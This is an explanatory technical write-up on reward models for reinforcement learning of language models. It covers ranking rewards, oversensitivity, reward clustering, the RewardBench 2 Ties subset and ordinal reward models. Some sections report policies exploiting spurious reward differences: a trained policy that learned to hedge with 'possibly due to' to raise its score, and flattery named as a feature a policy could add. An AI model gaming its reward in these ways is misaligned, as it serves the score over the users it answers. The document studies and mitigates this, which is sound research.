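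In a fairer test, the probability reward used as many judgements as the ranking methods. With smaller reward models, averaging the probabilities from repeated judgements scored 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for anchors, so more computation alone doesn't explain the ranking methods' advantage.

A likely reason is that the probability reward compares every response with the same reference. Repeating that comparison better estimates a response's chance of beating the reference, but doesn't show how it would fare against other responses. Comparisons with several responses can separate two candidates that both beat the reference easily. Using more anchors also helped, although results levelled off or fell slightly by 256 anchors, perhaps because many were alike.

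Like a single reference response, fixed anchors become less informative once the policy beats nearly all of them. If two responses each have an independent 95% chance of beating each of eight anchors, they get the same number of wins 52% of the time, compared with about 20% if each chance is 50%. Replacing the anchors during training would keep the comparisons closer, but the same reward would mean something different at each stage.

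Ranking within the group has a different weakness, which is that win counts ignore how much responses differ in quality. If eight equally good responses are put in a strict order, their GRPO advantages still range from 1.53 down to −1.53.

The improvement in the policies suggests that the rankings contain useful information, but it doesn't show how many levels are worth keeping. A developer could test this by grouping the win counts into three levels and training two policies. One would receive rewards with ties broken by the original win counts, and the other would receive rewards with ties broken at random. If the two policies performed equally well over several runs, the finer distinctions would have added nothing useful.

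## When are a few discrete scores better than a continuous one?

Recovering finer scores helps only if the responses differ in quality. Many prompts have several equally good answers, and a continuous score almost always gives them different scores anyway. In *Discretizing Reward Models* (June 2026), Viswanathan and colleagues argue that policies learn to exploit these differences, so developers should group scores into a few levels on purpose.

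### Equally good answers, different scores

Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. The table shows the scores that two reward models, the first-generation Skywork model and ArmoRM, gave to seven of the eight answers tested.

| Answer | Event won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
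| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same final as partners, but their Skywork scores are 6.5 points apart. Farah, a correct answer, scores lower than Sock, a wrong one.

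Suppose a GRPO group consists of four answers, one naming each of the doubles champions. All four are correct, but the Skywork scores give the Strýcová answer an advantage of 1.40 and the Farah answer one of −1.21, so training would make the policy name Strýcová more often. The only harm here is less varied answers. The harm is greater when the score depends on something the policy can add to any answer, such as flattery.

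One might object that the answers aren't equally good, because most people who ask about Wimbledon expect to hear about the singles. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that people's average preferences between such answers should usually be equal, and they attribute any differences to personal context, interpretation or bias. Their whole argument depends on this judgement about what counts as quality.

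Oversensitivity should also matter more as the policy improves. Suppose good responses score 1 point higher than bad ones on average, and the scores within each group are spread evenly over a range of 1 point. Differences within the two groups then account for 25% of the variance in scores when half of the policy's responses are good, 48% when 90% are good, and 89% when 99% are good. Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance slows learning, but by this argument the policy learns something useful only from variance between responses of different quality.

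### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. For responses a and b to the same prompt,

discriminative ability = P(score of a > score of b + ε, when a is better);

specificity = P(the scores differ by at most ε, when a and b are equally good).

The tolerance ε is the largest score difference that counts as a tie. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% on the Wimbledon answers but a specificity of only 25%, so its oversensitivity (1 minus specificity) is 75%.

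Accuracy combines the two measures if the test includes equally good pairs and counts them as correct only when their scores tie. With a tolerance of zero,

accuracy = (share of unequal pairs × discriminative ability) + (share of equal pairs × specificity).

If the two responses are equally good in 40% of pairs, a reward model that orders all the other pairs correctly but never gives a tie is 60% accurate. Most benchmarks contain no equal pairs, so the same model would be 100% accurate on them. Discriminative ability counts ties as errors, so it penalises coarse scores whenever they tie two responses that differ in quality.

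### Why a threshold can beat the raw score

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that discrete scores can do better on the two measures together. In the proof, each response has a whole-number quality level, and its score is proportional to that level plus noise. If neighbouring levels are 1 point apart, the noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Scores at different levels never overlap, so a better response always scores higher.

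"Noise" here means any part of the score that doesn't reflect quality. The same response gets the same noise every time, so a policy can learn which features of a response raise the noise.

For two equally good responses, the noise differs by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)². For two responses one level apart, the better one leads by less than ε with probability ε²/2. This gives

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)²; discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2.

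| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 0.67 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average is ½ + ε − ¾ε², which peaks at 5/6 when ε is 2/3. A wider tolerance ignores more noise but also more real differences. If there are only two quality levels, a threshold halfway between them avoids this trade-off by giving every good response a 1 and every bad response a 0, so both measures reach 100%. The advantage over raw scores may be even larger in training, because GRPO responds to every difference in score, however small.

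The proof assumes that the developer knows where to put the threshold. If it is a quarter of a point too high, a quarter of the good responses get a 0. Discriminative ability drops to 75%, and specificity among good responses drops to 62.5%. If pairs of good responses are as common as pairs of bad ones, the average of discriminative ability and overall specificity is 78%, which is below the 5/6 that raw scores can reach. A threshold through the middle of the good responses would give two equally good responses different scores half the time.

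The number of levels matters too. With three equally common quality levels, a single threshold leaves two of them tied, so discriminative ability can't exceed two thirds.

The proof also assumes that noise never reverses the order of two responses of different quality. Viswanathan and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the noise follow a bell curve, still with two quality levels. They prove that a midpoint threshold has a higher average than raw scores at every tolerance smaller than the gap between the levels. But if the gap is two standard deviations of the noise, the threshold lowers discriminative ability from 92% to 71%, while raising specificity from 0% to 73%. With half credit for ties, ranking accuracy drops less, from 92% to 84%.

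Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how the scores are used. In best-of-N sampling, an arbitrary preference between equally good responses does no harm, so the raw score would be better. In reinforcement learning, the same preference can gradually change how the policy writes.

### Finding the levels by clustering

In practice nobody knows where the thresholds belong, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of responses. Their method, reward clustering, first measures how uncertain each score is. It runs the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of the network's internal values each time (Monte Carlo dropout). A score that changes a lot between runs counts as uncertain.

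For each pair of responses, the method then estimates the probability that the true scores lie within a distance Δ of each other:

P = Φ((Δ − d) / S) − Φ((−Δ − d) / S).

Here d is the difference between the two scores, S is the square root of the sum of their variances across the dropout runs, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The method merges responses into a cluster only if P exceeds a minimum for every pair in it. The lowest cluster gets the lowest reward, the next gets one point more, and so on.

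For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 points and the minimum probability is 0.8. If the dropout runs give every Wimbledon answer a standard deviation of 2, answers up to about 7.6 points apart can share a cluster. The seven answers in the table then form two clusters, one with Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, and the other with Cabal, Sock, Farah and Hingis. Strýcová and Hsieh now get the same reward, as they should. But both men's doubles champions get the same reward as the two wrong answers, although Cabal originally scored higher than either. Clustering can remove small preferences but can't correct a reward model that badly underrates a right answer.

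The settings matter a lot, and Viswanathan and colleagues chose them using only 13 handwritten prompts. ArmoRM's scores are much smaller, so its Δ is 0.08. Varying the number of dropout runs between 3 and 12 made almost no difference, which suggests that Δ may account for most of the effect. A simpler rule that merges scores within a fixed distance might perform as well, but Viswanathan and colleagues don't report testing one. Clustering increased the average training time by 15%.

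### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues included a test for this problem in RewardBench 2, the Ties subset, whose 102 prompts they wrote by hand with some help from AI models. Each prompt has one or more right answers and several wrong ones. A reward model has to pass two checks:

- accuracy: every right answer scores higher than every wrong one;
- margin: the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

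Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model scores red 5.0, green 4.6, blue 4.2 and black 3.0. The model passes the accuracy check because every right answer outscores black. It also passes the margin check because the lowest-scoring right answer beats black by 1.2, which is more than the 0.8 spread among the right answers. If black scored 3.8, that lead would shrink to 0.4 and the model would pass only the accuracy check. Accuracy makes up 60% of the final score and margin 40%, according to Viswanathan and colleagues. Ai2 says the aim is for a model to favour right answers over wrong ones more strongly than it distinguishes between right ones.

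A reward model can pass the margin check and still be somewhat oversensitive. Scoring real rainbow colours well above black does not help when every response in a GRPO group names a real one. The scores then differ only between correct answers, and GRPO magnifies those differences.

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore applied their own measures to the subset, treating all right answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They put the scores for each prompt on a common scale and allowed a tolerance of 10% of the spread, which gave the raw scores their best results in most cases. The table shows each measure before and after clustering.

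| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Benchmark's accuracy | Benchmark's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% | 80.2% → 69.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% | 71.4% → 56.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% | 67.7% → 45.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% | 49.4% → 43.7% |

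Clustering raised the average of discriminative ability and specificity for all four models. Merging responses at random would not produce this result. For Skywork V1, clustering tied about 18% of the equally good pairs that had received different scores, but only about 2% of the pairs the model had ordered correctly.

The benchmark's own final score falls for all four models. Its accuracy check fails a whole prompt if even one right answer ties with one wrong answer, so a model that loses 1.8 points of discriminative ability can lose 24.5 points of accuracy. That check is probably too strict as a guide to training, where one such tie does little harm. Even so, GRM's discriminative ability fell by 14 points, which is not the modest loss that Viswanathan and colleagues describe.

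The size of the gain is also uncertain. Viswanathan and colleagues report a specificity of 52.5% for Skywork V1 in their main results. In a separate test of the number of dropout runs, they report 43.6% at the default of four runs, barely above the raw score's 42.4%. They don't explain why the two tests' results differ.

They also tried a much simpler method, giving a 1 to scores above the median for the prompt and a 0 to the rest. The average of the two measures was 62–64%, lower than with the raw scores for every reward model. The median always splits the answers in half, even if most of them are right, so this result shows how a badly placed threshold can hurt performance on real data.

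Ordinary training can also improve the Ties score. Malik and colleagues trained reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with two preference datasets. The best models trained on only one dataset scored 56.0% and 62.4% on Ties, while the best model trained on both scored 87.6%. So some oversensitivity may come from limited training data rather than from continuous scores themselves.

### A policy that learns to hedge

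Viswanathan and colleagues built a small preference into a reward model to test whether policies would exploit it. The main goal was to follow precise instructions, but the reward model also gave higher scores to hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" than to words such as "absolutely", which was unwanted.

They sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and made two kinds of preference pair. In one, the chosen response followed the instruction and the rejected one didn't, with no difference in tone. In the other, the responses were equally correct and the chosen one hedged. They then trained one reward model on data with 10% hedging pairs and another on data with 20%, and used each to train policies.

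With 20% hedging pairs and raw scores, the policies got better at following instructions at first, then got worse as they hedged more. One test prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to enter but hard to leave. After 32 training steps, the raw-score policy answered that it was most likely a casino, and by step 112 it repeated "possibly due to" throughout its answer. With clustered rewards, the policy settled on a plain answer by step 64 and gave the same one at step 112.

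With 10% hedging pairs, raw scores still reduced performance, but by less. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well here but very badly with 20% hedging pairs. Clustering preserved the main skill with both reward models.

The experiment is good evidence that a small preference can take over training and that clustering can prevent it. But Viswanathan and colleagues designed the side preference to be weaker than the main one, as their theory requires. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, some real reward models gave style more weight than substance, and clustering would not correct errors that large.

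### Twenty-four comparisons with existing reward models

In the broader test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using the same four reward models as in the Ties experiment. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from maths and instruction-following datasets and half from real conversations. None of the rewards came from verifying answers. The researchers used two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model and ran each setup three times. They compared raw and clustered rewards on IFEval, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH, for a total of 24 comparisons.

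Clustering did significantly better in ten of 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the rest. Viswanathan and colleagues call a difference significant if the ranges within one standard deviation of the two averages don't overlap. This is a lenient standard for three runs, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce ten gains and no losses. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because each trained policy was evaluated on all three tests.

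The MATH results show what lies behind these counts. The policy scored 47.2% before training.

| Reward model | Penalty | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Weak | 48.0 ± 1.3% | 49.6 ± 0.5% |
| Skywork V1 | Strong | 51.9 ± 0.3% | 52.6 ± 0.4% |
| Skywork V2 | Weak | 50.1 ± 1.6% | 47.8 ± 1.5% |
| Skywork V2 | Strong | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 33.4 ± 28.3% |
| GRM | Weak | 39.5 ± 0.9% | 45.9 ± 1.4% |
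| GRM | Strong | 48.5 ± 0.3% | 49.0 ± 0.5% |
| ArmoRM | Weak | 19.1 ± 27.0% | 38.0 ± 2.3% |
| ArmoRM | Strong | 20.8 ± 16.8% | 45.1 ± 1.5% |

The large gains from clustering came with reward models that damaged the policy without it. Clustering limited the damage from ArmoRM, but the policy still ended below its starting score. With the Skywork models, which already trained the policy fairly well, clustering changed little or made the average worse.

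The 18-point drop for Skywork V2 falls short of significance only because the runs varied so much. In one run, the policy answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question. ArmoRM's clustered scores with the weak penalty led to the same failure, as did some of the raw scores. Clustering therefore reduces the risk of a collapsed run but does not remove it.

A stronger penalty gave some of the same benefit as clustering. With GRM's raw scores, increasing the penalty raised the MATH result from 39.5% to 48.5%, which is higher than the result from clustering with the weak penalty. A developer might reasonably try a stronger penalty before clustering.

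All of these experiments used the same base model, and GRPO was the only algorithm in the 24 comparisons. Clustering may help GRPO especially, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. An algorithm without that step might gain less.

### What discrete rewards lose

Responses whose scores differ by less than Δ may still differ in quality. If a policy improves its essays through many small changes, each worth 2 points on a reward model's scale, a Δ of 10 would hide most of them. GRPO would learn nothing from a group in which every essay fell into the same cluster. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretisation could slow learning and lower the best result a policy can reach. Their 24 comparisons use final test scores, so they don't measure any slowdown. MATH and GSM8K answers are also either right or wrong, which suits a method that discards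 finer distinctions, so writing quality would be a harder test.

By contrast, Liu, Pan and colleagues favor finer preference labels and think a reward model should learn the share of people who prefer a response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. If 60% of people would rather hear about Djokovic than Farah, the target score gap under their loss is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Viswanathan and colleagues would want no gap, since both answers are correct. Which approach is right depends on whether the policy should please the majority or merely be correct, and that choice can't be settled with a benchmark.

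The two approaches agree when people are evenly split. Liu, Pan and colleagues label such a pair 0.5, so the loss is lowest when both responses get the same score. In their experiment, replacing a quarter of the training labels with ties cut the Gemma model's loss on held-out pairs from 6.48 to 0.60. A model that gave every response the same score would get 0.69. Without ties, the model ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, but its loss was so high that it must have been extremely confident about some of its mistakes. Training on ties may therefore make the reward model itself less oversensitive, though the experiment didn't measure specificity.

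### Levels in the labels

Ordinal reward models use several levels of preference without making the reward itself discrete. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train on labels that run from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their model learns thresholds along with the scores, and these divide the possible score differences into bands, one for each label. The probability of a label is

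P(label) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d),

where d is the difference between the two scores. If the thresholds on the positive side were 1, 3 and 5, a difference of 2 would give "slightly better" a probability of 46%, and "about equal" and "better" 22% each.

Ordinal reward models still give each response a continuous score, so equally good responses would still get different scores in GRPO training. Viswanathan and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe these models as structurally identical to discretised ones. However, the "about equal" band that ordinal models learn could be used to set Δ from thousands of human labels instead of 13 handwritten prompts.

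On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues' best version made 282 errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. In those errors, the worse response led by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for Bradley–Terry. The drop in errors is a clear improvement, but the smaller lead is harder to interpret because the new method also limits the size of the thresholds, which may shrink all the scores. GRPO would cancel out such a change of scale. Comparing the lead in errors with the model's typical lead on correct pairs would show whether it was less confident when wrong. Against three other ways of using graded labels, the same version had the highest average in seven of 12 combinations of benchmark, training data and base model.

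They also tested whether a developer could add the thresholds after training. On 448 test pairs, the jointly trained model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time, compared with at most 16.1% for thresholds added to finished reward models. Guessing evenly among the seven labels would be right 14% of the time, so the added thresholds barely beat chance. This may reflect a poor fit rather than a general limit, so it is weak evidence against clustering, which also works on a finished model. Predicting how strongly people prefer a response is also a different task from recognising that two responses are equally good.

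### Where the levels come from

Binary verifiable rewards are the simplest useful case of discrete scores. A program gives 1 to a correct maths answer and 0 to a wrong one, so two correct answers always get the same reward. If correctness is all that matters and the checker is reliable, both discriminative ability and specificity are 100%. Viswanathan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has been most reliable on tasks of this kind. However, a binary reward doesn't favour a clear solution over a confusing one, or give credit for getting most of the way to an answer.

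Written reasoning or preference training can polarise a reward model's scores so that it also outputs almost only 0s and 1s, but these scores do not necessarily correspond to wrong and right. The model may give opposite scores to two equally good responses, which is the most extreme form of oversensitivity.

Whole-number ratings have a different problem because their boundaries are the same for every prompt, regardless of where the differences in quality fall. Two equally good responses can get different ratings if a boundary falls between them, and responses of different quality can tie, as many did in Landesberg's test of GPT-5.

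A developer can check whether a reward model's levels are useful by collecting prompts with several answers that people judge equally good and others that they judge clearly worse. The check needs to measure both how often the model ties the equally good answers (specificity) and how often it scores them above the worse ones (discriminative ability). A model that gives every answer a 9 has 100% specificity but zero discriminative ability, while one that never gives a tie has zero specificity but may have 100% discriminative ability. The test answers should resemble the policy's own, because a threshold that separates a rainbow colour from black may not separate a good essay from a better one.
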